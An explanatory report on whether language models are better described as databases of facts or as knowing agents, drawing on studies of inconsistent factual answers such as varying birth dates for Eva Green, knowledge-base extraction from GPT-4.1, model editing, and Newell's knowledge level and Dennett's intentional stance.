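# The database and knowing-agent metaphors for language models, and what inconsistent retrieval does to them

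## How a language model answers a factual question, and why people use metaphors for it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on so many documents that it can also answer questions about law, chemistry or film stars. People who explain how it does this usually use one of two metaphors. The database metaphor compares the model to a store of facts, where asking a question means looking up a fact. The knowing-agent metaphor compares it to someone who holds beliefs, knows some facts and answers from them.

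Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answer, which is hard to reconcile with either the database or the knowing-agent metaphor. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, for the birth date of the French actress Eva Green, who was born on 6 July 1980. The prompt "The precise date Eva Green was born, using the YYYY-MM-DD format, is" produced 6 February 1980. With "exact" in place of "precise" the answer became 6 March, and with "precise birth date" it became 6 August.

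A database with one record for Green would return that record however the user phrased the query. A person who knew Green's birthday would give the same date whether asked for the "exact" or the "precise" date, and a person who did not know it would have little reason to give three different dates with equal confidence.

In this report, inconsistent retrieval means giving conflicting answers like these to requests for the same fact when nothing relevant to the fact has changed. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing a little about how a language model produces an answer.

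### From a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number called a weight. Training consists of adjusting those numbers, a little at a time, until the network does its task well. The task, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, is to predict the next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could follow:

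P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A birth date usually takes several such steps, so once the month is written, the network uses it as part of the input for predicting the day.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. The resulting model continues a page plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then tune it on examples of prompts with good responses, and on responses that people have ranked. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that tuning rewrites the same weights that carry what the model learned in pretraining, so it is not a filter added to an untouched store of facts.

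Tuning may also have affected the outputs about Eva Green, because Jacomy and Borra's prompts were unfinished sentences and Meta had tuned the model for conversation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) warn in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* that a tuned model may continue a sentence plausibly without ever stating the fact. Several of the outputs about Green did this, including one that contained the placeholder "[insert date]". Giving unfinished sentences to a conversational model can explain why a date is missing, but it explains less well why the dates that did appear disagree.

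Birthdays are also hard for the more basic reason that nothing in a person's name or career reveals the day, so a model cannot infer it from a pattern and has to learn each date separately. Only one of 365 possible dates is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on errors for facts of this kind. After pretraining, the rate of false statements should be at least the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The bound draws on an old statistical method that uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

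The bound applies to models that fit the training text well. A model that always produced "I don't know" would escape it but would fit the text very badly. Tuning could in principle teach a model to decline when it has little evidence, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

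What the network produces at each step, then, is a set of probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding method, turns them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. At temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

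pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model has written "1980-" and assigns a probability of 40 per cent to February, 30 to March, 20 to July and 10 to August. At temperature 1, repeated runs will produce February about four times in ten and July about two times in ten. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of February approaches 100 per cent and the method becomes greedy.

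If a slight rewording of the question moves February to 34 per cent and March to 36, greedy decoding switches from February to March. The user sees two contradictory dates, although the probabilities have barely changed. A temperature of zero removes variation between runs of one prompt but not between prompts, and it hides how close the probabilities were. Jacomy and Borra had set randomness as low as each model allowed, so random sampling does not account for Green's three birthdays. A near-tie like this one might, but the outputs alone are not enough to tell.

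### Three places an answer can come from

So far the date has come from the model's weights, but it could come from elsewhere. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory that people treat as one in everyday talk about what a model "remembers".

Parametric memory is the information in the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of the training data. It stays fixed while people use the model. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently given, including the question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. External memory is stored outside the model, in search indexes, user profiles and company files. The surrounding software copies pieces of it into the prompt when they seem useful.

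A model asked for Eva Green's birthday can draw on any of these. If the user pastes in her biography, the model only has to copy the date. If the product runs a web search first, the date comes from a website. The source can make a large difference to reliability. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which adding retrieved documents improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent, with the weights unchanged.

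Testing the weights therefore requires excluding the other two. Jacomy and Borra found that they had to open a new chat for every question when they used a chatbot, because the model repeats an earlier answer if it is still in the context. Google's Gemini gave them better answers than other chatbots did, and some of its answers mentioned that sources disagreed about a date, but they treated it as a system in which the language model was only one of several parts.

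The dispute over the two metaphors mainly concerns parametric memory, the facts a model can produce from its weights alone. When an assistant searches an index and quotes what it finds, "database" literally describes part of the machinery, so the term isn't contested there. Calderon and colleagues draw the same boundary, defining factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools.

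### What a metaphor is good for

Most people who use a language model will never inspect its weights, but they can quickly form expectations by comparing it to something familiar, such as a catalogue they have searched or a colleague they have asked. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that people who draw an analogy find the same system of relations in two different things, and are then encouraged to carry inferences from one to the other. Lin calls the resulting ideas about language models folk theories, meaning informal explanations that guide how people act towards a technology, and notes that researchers and policymakers hold them too.

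Scientists use comparisons in much the same way. In her account of how they do this, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided a comparison into three parts, using names from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the features that the two things share, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the familiar thing that the other may or may not have.

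The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates the scheme with an eighteenth-century argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have moons, and Earth supports life. Whether Mars does too belongs to the neutral part, which for Hesse is what makes a comparison useful, because it gives investigators something to look for next.

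Some people have thought such comparisons not worth keeping. Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) opens with an imagined dialogue on the question between the physicists Pierre Duhem and Norman Campbell, according to the memoir *Mary Brenda Hesse*. Duhem dismisses models as psychological aids that a finished theory can do without, while Campbell holds that they are essential to forming and justifying theories.

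Her scheme fits language models well. Like a database, a model returns facts on request, but its weights contain no labelled row for Eva Green. Like a knowledgeable person, it answers in sentences and will discuss its answers, but it has no body and no life outside its training. Both comparisons can be tested because they suggest that a model's answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. Until someone checks whether it does, this similarity belongs to the neutral part of both comparisons.

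A failed test moves one feature from the neutral column to the negative one, but it does not by itself show that the comparison was useless. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory eventually explained spectra differently, but the acoustic comparison had helped physicists decide where to look, and new discoveries were easier to notice because they differed from what the comparison had led physicists to expect.

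The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes misleading analogies that become entrenched because people collect data in a form that suits the analogies. Testing a model by asking each factual question once, in one wording, comes close to this. Such a test can reveal wrong answers, but it cannot reveal a model contradicting itself, so it leaves untested the assumption that the model has a stable store of facts or stable beliefs.

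### Consistent answers and correct answers

An answer is correct if the date it gives matches the facts, while self-consistency is the degree to which a set of answers agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. (Engineers also use "self-consistency" to name a decoding method, which is not the meaning here.) Jacomy and Borra asked several models the birth-date question in 32 different wordings, and their records include a real example of each combination of correctness and self-consistency.

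| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | GPT-4 on Steve Jobs: 24 February 1955 for all 32 wordings | Falcon-7B on Roman Tesfaye, a former First Lady of Ethiopia: one date throughout, nowhere near 16 April 1968 |
| **Inconsistent** | Llama-2-7B on Eva Green: many dates, with the right one in a single output | Falcon-7B on the singer Elliott Smith: many dates, none near 6 August 1969 |

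These models are from 2023, and the table doesn't show how often each combination occurred then or occurs now. It does show that a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Falcon-7B, an open model about the same size as the Llama model, gave the same wrong answer about Tesfaye every time.

A person has only one birth date, so if a model gives conflicting dates, at least one must be wrong. A user can tell this without knowing the right date. Answers that agree can still all be wrong, so Jacomy and Borra's claim that consistency and correctness are independent a priori is true in that direction only. People mostly ask questions whose answers they do not know, so agreement between answers is often the only thing they can check.

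### Ways of asking again

The simplest check is to repeat the prompt unchanged. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Repeating a prompt shows how widely the probabilities are spread only if the decoding method samples. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same text every time, however widely they are spread. Calderon and colleagues therefore draw eight responses to each question at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

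Asking for the same fact in different words can expose a conflict even under greedy decoding, and the change can be tiny. When Jacomy and Borra changed only the capital letter at the start of the first Eva Green prompt, the output gave the date first as unknown and then as 6 July 1980, which is correct. Larger changes need more care because two wordings seldom mean exactly the same thing. For example, without the instruction about format, "birth day" could be a request for a day of the week.

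Reversal tests a fact in both directions. If a source text states that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question gives the band and asks for the club. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band, which the text named first. The two questions have different answers, so the tester compares whether the model answers each one correctly. The method is less suitable for some facts. For example, a great many people share Eva Green's date of birth, so "Who was born on 6 July 1980?" has no single correct answer.

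The last variation is to ask the question in another language. Jacomy and Borra place their method close to earlier work on whether multilingual models give the same facts in each language. A birthday does not depend on the language of the question, but the amount of training text about a French actress may well differ between French and English. Date conventions differ too. "06/07/1980" is 6 July in Paris and 7 June in New York, and a tester who forgets this can record a false contradiction.

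## The model as a database: where the idea came from and what it predicts

The database metaphor came from an attempt to save work. A knowledge base is a database of facts, usually stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). To build one from text, engineers needed a chain of programs that found names, worked out what each name referred to and classified the relations between them, and each program passed its errors on to the next. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues suggested querying a language model instead in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019).

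The LAMA test (short for Language Model Analysis) turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. The best model was BERT-large, a Google model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. Across 41 kinds of relation from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, its first choice was right 32.3 per cent of the time on average. A conventional extraction program, given sentences that contained the facts and generous help in matching names, scored 33.8 per cent.

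BERT-large did far better on some facts than on others. It scored 74.5 per cent on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and 1.4 per cent on birth dates, even though LAMA accepted only single-token answers, which rules out full dates. In one published example, a near-tie of the kind described above, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. Both log probabilities round to −1.8.

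Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template for each relation and found that other templates could give better or worse results. They therefore called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, and defended this by comparison with databases, where a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing if the knowledge base calls the relation "works-for". A database gives stable answers only after someone has translated the question into its query language. A language model interprets the question and retrieves the fact in one computation, so a user who gets a wrong date can't tell whether the interpretation or the retrieval failed.

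Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead of sentences with gaps. They tuned Google's T5 models on questions and answers, then tested them on new questions with no documents to consult, a setup they compared to a closed-book exam. The smallest model, with 220 million weights, answered 29.1 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly. The largest, with 11 billion, answered 50.1 per cent, and extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised that to 60.5 per cent.

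These scores rivalled those of systems that searched for the answer, but Roberts and colleagues listed drawbacks to their approach. Nothing guaranteed that training would teach the model a particular fact. Nobody could update or remove a fact directly, and the model did not show where an answer came from and produced realistic-looking answers when it was uncertain. A follow-up on a similar model, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), found that the model had difficulty retaining details and answering questions about those it did retain.

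These results are out of date as measurements. Even Llama-2-7B, the small model that gave three different birthdays for Eva Green, has about twenty times as many weights as BERT-large.

### Looking for the records inside the network

If a model stores facts, it should be possible to find where it stores them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed the feed-forward layers as a candidate in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database. A program supplies a key, such as "Eva Green, born", and gets back the value stored under it.

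A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that its layers update one after another. A typical layer does this in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "Green" can reflect the "Eva" before it. The feed-forward step then updates each vector separately. Leaving out some details, it computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector. Each kᵢ is a key, a list of weights as long as x, and the product x · kᵢ is large when the vector and the key point in similar directions. The function f reduces poor matches to zero or close to it. Each vᵢ is a value, another list of weights. The layer multiplies every value by the strength of its key's match, sums the results and adds the total to the token's vector. If a value raises the score of the token "July", a strong match with its key makes "July" a more probable output.

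Geva and colleagues found that many keys match recognisable patterns in text, with patterns of wording more common in the lower layers and patterns of meaning more common in the upper ones. But the terms "key" and "value" make the formula sound more like a database than it is. A database key either matches or doesn't and picks out one record, whereas in a feed-forward layer many keys match to some degree and the output blends all their values. Rewording a question changes x, and therefore how strongly each key matches. This is one way a small change of wording could switch the model between two nearly tied answers.

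In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a particular fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the vectors from every layer. They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made the model answer wrongly, and put the saved vectors back one at a time to see which ones restored the correct answer. Vectors from the middle layers at the last token of the name often did. They concluded that feed-forward steps in those layers retrieve facts about the subject, and they devised a method that edits a fact by changing the feed-forward weights in one layer.

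A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer, because many layers contribute to an answer and changing any of them may alter it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

Editing one fact also tends not to update related facts. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) generated text from Wikidata entries in which some properties made others likely, as a place of birth makes a certain citizenship likely. They trained a language model from scratch on this text, then edited single facts. After the edits, the language model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from those of a statistical model that calculates exactly how much each should change.

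This result counts against the knowing-agent metaphor more than against the database metaphor. In an ordinary database, correcting someone's birthplace leaves the citizenship field unchanged unless somebody has written a rule that connects the two. People expect the citizenship to change as well when they treat the edit as a rational change of belief. The database metaphor predicts only that every later query for the birthplace will return the new value and that unrelated records will stay as they were.

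### What a database guarantees

A single row is enough to show the other promises. Suppose that a table called "people" contains this record of the mathematician Alan Turing:

| name | died_in | spouse | source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Wilmslow | none | reference 17 |

The query `SELECT died_in FROM people WHERE name = 'Alan Turing'` returns Wilmslow. Reversing the condition to `'Alan Turing' = name` doesn't change the result. The inverse query, `SELECT name FROM people WHERE died_in = 'Wilmslow'`, returns Turing, along with anyone else in the table who died there.

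In a database, a query for a person who has no row returns no rows. This is different from finding "none" in the spouse column of Turing's row, which records that he never married. An update that names Turing changes only his row. Another column stores the source, so a user can fetch it together with the fact.

Taken literally, the database metaphor predicts that a language model will do all of this. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) compared knowledge bases with GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, and used Turing for many of their examples. Marriages are a convenient test of inverse queries, because if A is married to B, then B is married to A. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs in a collection of 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

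| What a database guarantees | What models have done |
|---|---|
| Equivalent queries return the same record | Llama-2-7B moved Eva Green's birthday from February to March when "exact" replaced "precise" |
| Inverse queries work | Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's marriages were only 16 per cent complete in both directions |
| A missing record returns nothing | GPT-3's top continuation of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington" |
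| One record can change alone | Razniewski and colleagues describe the side effects of adding a fact to a model as unpredictable |
| A source can accompany the record | GPT-3 had Turing die in Warrington and gave no clue to the origin of the error |

Razniewski and colleagues found a possible origin for Warrington. A memorial plaque to Turing hangs at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, but they could not confirm that this was the cause. GPT-3 invented a wife for Turing partly because developers had not yet tuned this version for conversation, which made it likely to continue "Alan Turing married" with a name.

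The figure for marriages also needs careful interpretation, since a statement could be missing only because nobody had asked GPT-4.1 for it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. GPT-4.1 named the right spouse in 9 per cent of cases, gave an empty answer in 13 per cent and made something up in the rest. The original collection had missed all of these cases, so the model's success rate for marriages in general may well be higher.

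More recent models can still fail to meet the first guarantee. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares a model's answer to a complicated question with its answer to the same question broken into simpler steps. Even for the most accurate models in the study, the two answers agreed only 59.7 per cent of the time on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. A database can split up a complicated query without changing the result. But the model may have retrieved the same facts both times and combined them wrongly, so this is weaker evidence about retrieval than Green's birthdays are.

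Models do have some advantages. GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, whereas the major knowledge bases had no field for "worked with". Razniewski and colleagues also looked up the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is French and American. Wikidata listed only France. GPT-3 gave France a probability of 67 per cent, Canada 26 per cent and the United States very little. Wikidata's answer was incomplete, but GPT-3's contained an error, which is worse for a curator. Razniewski and colleagues concluded that models should help people check knowledge bases rather than replace them.

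### When there is no record to return

The empty result may be the most important of these guarantees to a user, who otherwise can't tell a retrieved fact from a guess. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) tested 26 models for it in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* They took 3,000 questions whose answers the models should have seen in training and wrote another 3,000 that no model could answer, about future events or invented people. One template asked for an invented person's birth date.

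Zheng and colleagues scored the answerable questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that gets 60 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong scores 20, while one that gets 50 per cent right, gets 10 per cent wrong and declines the rest scores 40. For the unanswerable questions, they measured how often a model declined or otherwise gave no usable answer.

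Zheng and colleagues also turned each question into 20 multiple-choice versions that included the model's original answer, and counted how often the model chose that answer again. They wanted models to be consistent when right and inconsistent when wrong. Inconsistent wrong answers are useful to users because the changes warn them that something is wrong, but nobody would want a database to behave this way.

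When the prompts contained no worked examples, models that stuck to their right answers also tended to stick to their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.81. Larger models did worse on the unanswerable questions and were more consistent even when wrong. They gave stable answers, as a database does, to questions for which a database would have returned nothing. All 26 models date from before mid-April 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores, but the test shows why stable answers alone are poor evidence of a stored record.

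*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that the problem comes from how models represent information. On this view, a model's confidence attaches to phrasings rather than to the facts they express, so nobody can isolate one fact, trace its source or update it. The paper says that a pure language model would refute this view if its confidence stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation, and across everything its claims imply.

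Engineers can also get the guarantees by connecting the model to an actual database. *KARLA* (Crespin, 2026) describes a model that fetches facts from an outside knowledge base as it generates text. People can then trace a fact to its entry and correct it without retraining the model, and the weights only have to handle the language.

### Extracting a whole knowledge base

The owner of a database can list everything in it, but no one can read a list of facts off a model's weights. A program can instead prompt the model for everything it can produce about one subject, pick out the names in the answers, and then prompt it about each of those. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used this method on GPT-4.1, at a cost of $14,000, to produce the collection in which Ghosh and colleagues counted marriages.

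Ghosh and colleagues had another language model compare samples of the statements with web search results. It classified 75 per cent as true, whereas GPT-4.1 scores 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The extraction follows whatever names come up, so it can reach subjects that exam writers didn't think to ask about. Accuracy did not fall noticeably as the program moved on to more obscure subjects. A well-designed database would prevent some of the faults. For example, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave names under "children" and sometimes a number.

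A low score can reflect claims that could not be verified as well as false ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports on an encyclopedia written by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, in which checkers found 68.4 per cent of the claims true and only 1.2 per cent false. They could not verify the other 30 per cent or so.

Two complete exports of an unchanged database contain the same records. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the same is true of a model by running smaller extractions ten times each on GPT-4.1-mini. The topics were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and Germany's DAX 40 share index. They kept every setting fixed, with the temperature at zero, although this doesn't guarantee identical text from a commercial service.

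To compare two runs, they divided the number of names that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the share index. Some names differed only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When they counted very similar names as matches, between 58 and 69 per cent of the names in one run had a match in another.

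Part of the remaining difference comes from the method. If a run omits one king, the program never queries the model about him and may miss everyone it would have reached through him. The number of statements about King Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40, but the longest list included all 14 from the shortest, so the difference was omission, not contradiction. Giordano and Razniewski did not measure contradictions. Well-known names recurred more reliably than obscure ones. The results fit a stable core of facts with an unstable edge better than either a fixed set of records or pure improvisation.

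Changing the language of the prompts made a larger difference. The Turkish run on Babylon produced 412 names and the Italian run produced 11,759 before the researchers stopped it. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the names matched across languages. Some other models didn't finish even in English. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names for ancient Babylon, including the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. A model can always generate another plausible name, so it has no fixed stopping point like the last record in a database export.

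### Contradictions in the training text

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects that the database metaphor wrongly assumes the training text adds up to a consistent body of knowledge. Some texts state that the Earth is round and others that it is flat. Brette argues that a model trained on both will assert one or the other depending on the prompt, with equal confidence. Restricting the training text to textbooks wouldn't solve this, because scientists disagree and theories replace one another. A larger model wouldn't solve it either, because it would only model the same contradictions more accurately.

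Brette is right that training to predict text doesn't by itself settle disputes, but it doesn't follow that the answers must be inconsistent. If texts that describe the Earth as round far outnumber those that don't, "round" can remain the most probable answer under every ordinary wording. Contradictory sources are also an unlikely explanation for the wrong birthdays given for Eva Green, since each wrong date would have to appear in some text.

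A defender of the metaphor can also reply that databases hold conflicting records. Hase and colleagues point out that a knowledge base has no aim to store only consistent information, so its builders are responsible for any contradictions in it. Zheng and colleagues note that traditional knowledge bases use algorithms to detect and resolve conflicts.

This reply answers Brette's objection, but it doesn't explain inconsistent retrieval. If a database held two birth dates for Green from two sources, all equivalent queries for her birth date would return both. Llama-2-7B gave one date at a time, and which date it gave depended on the wording of the query.

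## The model as a knowing agent: where the idea came from and what it predicts

Programmers talked about what their programs "knew" long before there were language models. Artificial intelligence researchers around 1980 used "representation" almost as a technical term for the data structures that hold information in a program, while "knowledge" meant little more than whatever a representation has. Allen Newell, in *The Knowledge Level*, tried to give "knowledge" a meaning of its own. He presented the idea in August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and said it came from how his audience already treated knowledge in their work.

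Engineers can describe one computer at several levels: as voltages in a circuit, as bits moving between registers, or as a program working on symbols. Someone working at one level can mostly ignore the others. Newell proposed another level above the program, where the system is described as an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behavior. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

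Newell then defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to it so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. People make such ascriptions all the time, as in one of his examples: "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." The speaker predicts a repair without knowing what goes on in the mechanic's brain.

The same method works for GPT-4's answers about Steve Jobs's birth date. The observer ascribes to GPT-4 the goal of giving the user a correct answer and the knowledge that Jobs was born on 24 February 1955. The available actions are all the texts GPT-4 can produce. If the prompt is "The exact birth date of Steve Jobs is", only a text with that date achieves the goal, so the principle selects it. The principle selects the same date for Jacomy and Borra's other 31 wordings, and GPT-4 produced that date every time.

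Ascribing knowledge to the model also lets an observer predict its answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. If a user asks how old Jobs was on New Year's Day 1980, GPT-4 should answer 24. Newell made a similar point about chess. A good player might work out endlessly many things about a position, so an observer can't write down the player's knowledge as a finite list. He concluded that knowledge isn't a structure inside the machine. The program's data and processes produce the behaviour, and "knowledge" is the observer's way of describing what they make possible.

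The method explains much less of Llama-2-7B's output about Eva Green. The most common date, 6 February 1980, appears in only five of the 32 outputs. Ascribing ignorance accounts for seven others, which give the date as unknown or unavailable, but two of those then give a full date.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same practice from the observer's side. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, quotes his definition of the intentional stance, which is to interpret an entity's behaviour by treating it "as if it were a rational agent". Someone playing a chess computer cannot follow its calculations, but if they treat it as a player that wants to win and has noticed that its queen is threatened, they can expect it to move the queen.

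Newell held that the knowledge level is as real as the program level, and that a system either has a knowledge level or doesn't. He proposed its existence as a scientific hypothesis, which might turn out to be "dead wrong". Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, is a strategy that people can try on anything. Shanahan's examples include a watch that doesn't "realise" the clocks have changed and a phone that "thinks" it is in the car park.

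In Dennett's account, agents' beliefs are not merely pretend. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, class him as an interpretationist, someone who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and they explain it best. On this view, the system's internal workings are not directly relevant.

This affects how each of them can treat a failed prediction. Newell expected errors at lower levels to produce behaviour that the knowledge level can't explain, so an agent might know a birthday and still get it wrong because of a fault in the program. An interpretationist can also forgive an occasional slip, but the only evidence for the belief is the pattern of behaviour. If the predictions fail often enough, the agent doesn't have the belief on this view, so a fault in the program can't explain the errors as failures to express it.

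### How an ascription earns its place

Both accounts make it easy to say that a model knows something, because neither requires consciousness or any particular inner structure. Jacomy and Borra accept that language models know things in the engineering sense. An observer can describe the behaviour of even a bare next-token predictor in terms of goals and knowledge.

An observer who chooses a model's goals after seeing its outputs can make any behaviour look rational. When "exact" replaced "precise" in one prompt about Green, Llama-2-7B changed its answer from February to March. That change would be rational if the model's goal were to give those two answers to those two prompts, but this goal doesn't predict its answer when the word is "correct". The observer therefore has to specify the model's goals and knowledge before checking them against its outputs. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level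 Analysis of Learning Programs* makes this requirement part of a definition, calling a system predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality can predict its behaviour.

Some language-model systems do well by this standard. Coding agents, which use a model to write software, break a request into smaller tasks, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe these agents as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow the current plan. An observer who knows the request and has seen the test results can often guess the next step without knowing anything about the network. Goldstein and Levinstein count it as a complication that the goals come from the user's prompt, but Newell's definition doesn't depend on where goals come from.

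The knowing-agent metaphor's success with software doesn't guarantee that it will work for birthdays. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", meaning that it leaves whole ranges of behaviour unexplained. It can be used to predict that people will find their own bedroom, but it is poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. A birthday is more like the telephone number, because nothing else a person knows helps to reconstruct it. Jacomy and Borra therefore tested the metaphor on a kind of fact for which it is not very reliable even with people.

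### How users arrive at "it knows"

Most people who say a chatbot knows things have never read Newell or Dennett. Jacomy and Borra describe three mental models, including one meant to capture how their students think.

| Mental model | When a language model knows a fact | Does it know what it knows? |
|---|---|---|
| The layman's | Generally, much as people do, though it can be wrong | Yes, since it talks about its own knowledge |
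| The epistemologist's | Only when luck can't explain why it is right | No, unless developers add something to the model |
| The knowledge engineer's | When the ascription makes its behaviour rational | Yes, if it behaves accordingly |

The knowledge engineer's model comes from Newell. The epistemologist's model starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Jacomy and Borra accept perfect self-consistency as enough to rule out luck.

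The layman's model starts from what a user can see. The chatbot makes statements and answers factual questions. It acknowledges what it said earlier and comments on itself. It generally sounds confident, and it is often right. From this the user infers that the chatbot knows things:

1. It acknowledges its earlier statements and comments on itself, so it has access to information about itself.
2. It has that access and sounds confident, so it is committed to the truth of what it says. In other words, it has beliefs.
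3. Its beliefs are generally true, and something that can reflect on its beliefs presumably has grounds for them, so it knows.

This is a reasonable way to think about a stranger who answers questions well. Jacomy and Borra don't call users irrational, because people can presume that a speaker has grounds for an answer until there is evidence against it. But ordinary use rarely produces such evidence. People usually ask once and move on. If they ask again in the same chat, the model can repeat its earlier answer from the context, which makes it look as consistent as someone who believes the answer.

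The weakest step in the inference is from a model's comments about itself to the conclusion that it has access to its own internal states. Its training text includes many people claiming to be certain or admitting that they have forgotten something, so it can produce similar remarks whether or not anything in the network tracks how reliable its answers are.

In April 2024, Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT whether it knew when Jon Micah Sumrall, the singer of the rock band Kutless, was born. They repeated the question in five new chats and got five different dates, from October 1977 to May 1980. Wikipedia gives 13 October 1980. They also asked whether it knew the date with certainty. Sometimes the answer was yes, followed by a date, and sometimes it was no. Most often ChatGPT suggested that it didn't know but gave a date anyway. The wording was the same each time, so sampling could account for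 the variation, but a user who saw only one of these chats would have formed a definite and possibly wrong idea of what ChatGPT could recall.

### What a knowing agent should do

If a model knows Green's birthday and aims to answer truthfully, it should give the same date however the user words the question. In Newell's scheme, behaviour depends only on what the agent knows, what it wants and what it can do. The scheme leaves out how the agent stores or retrieves its knowledge, so replacing "precise" with "exact" in the question should make no difference.

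This prediction is strict, provided the agent takes both wordings as the same request. Someone who knows the date may still fail to recall it, or say June instead of July and then correct it. But failing to recall a date doesn't produce a different one, and a slip of the tongue shouldn't depend on which of two synonyms the other person used.

A knowing agent should also be able to reason with the fact. Anyone who knows that Green was born on 6 July 1980 should be able to work out that she was 19 at the start of 2000. At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. People don't, and Newell conceded that his scheme is poor at predicting what they will know about a new set of mathematical axioms after a short time with them. We should therefore expect less of people over long chains of reasoning, but they should still usually manage a single easy step. Another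 of his everyday examples was "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" The speaker still assumes that the other person knows the sum, but expects an explanation for the mistake. The database metaphor doesn't predict any ability to reason with a stored fact, because a database that holds a date of birth won't supply an age unless someone has written the calculation.

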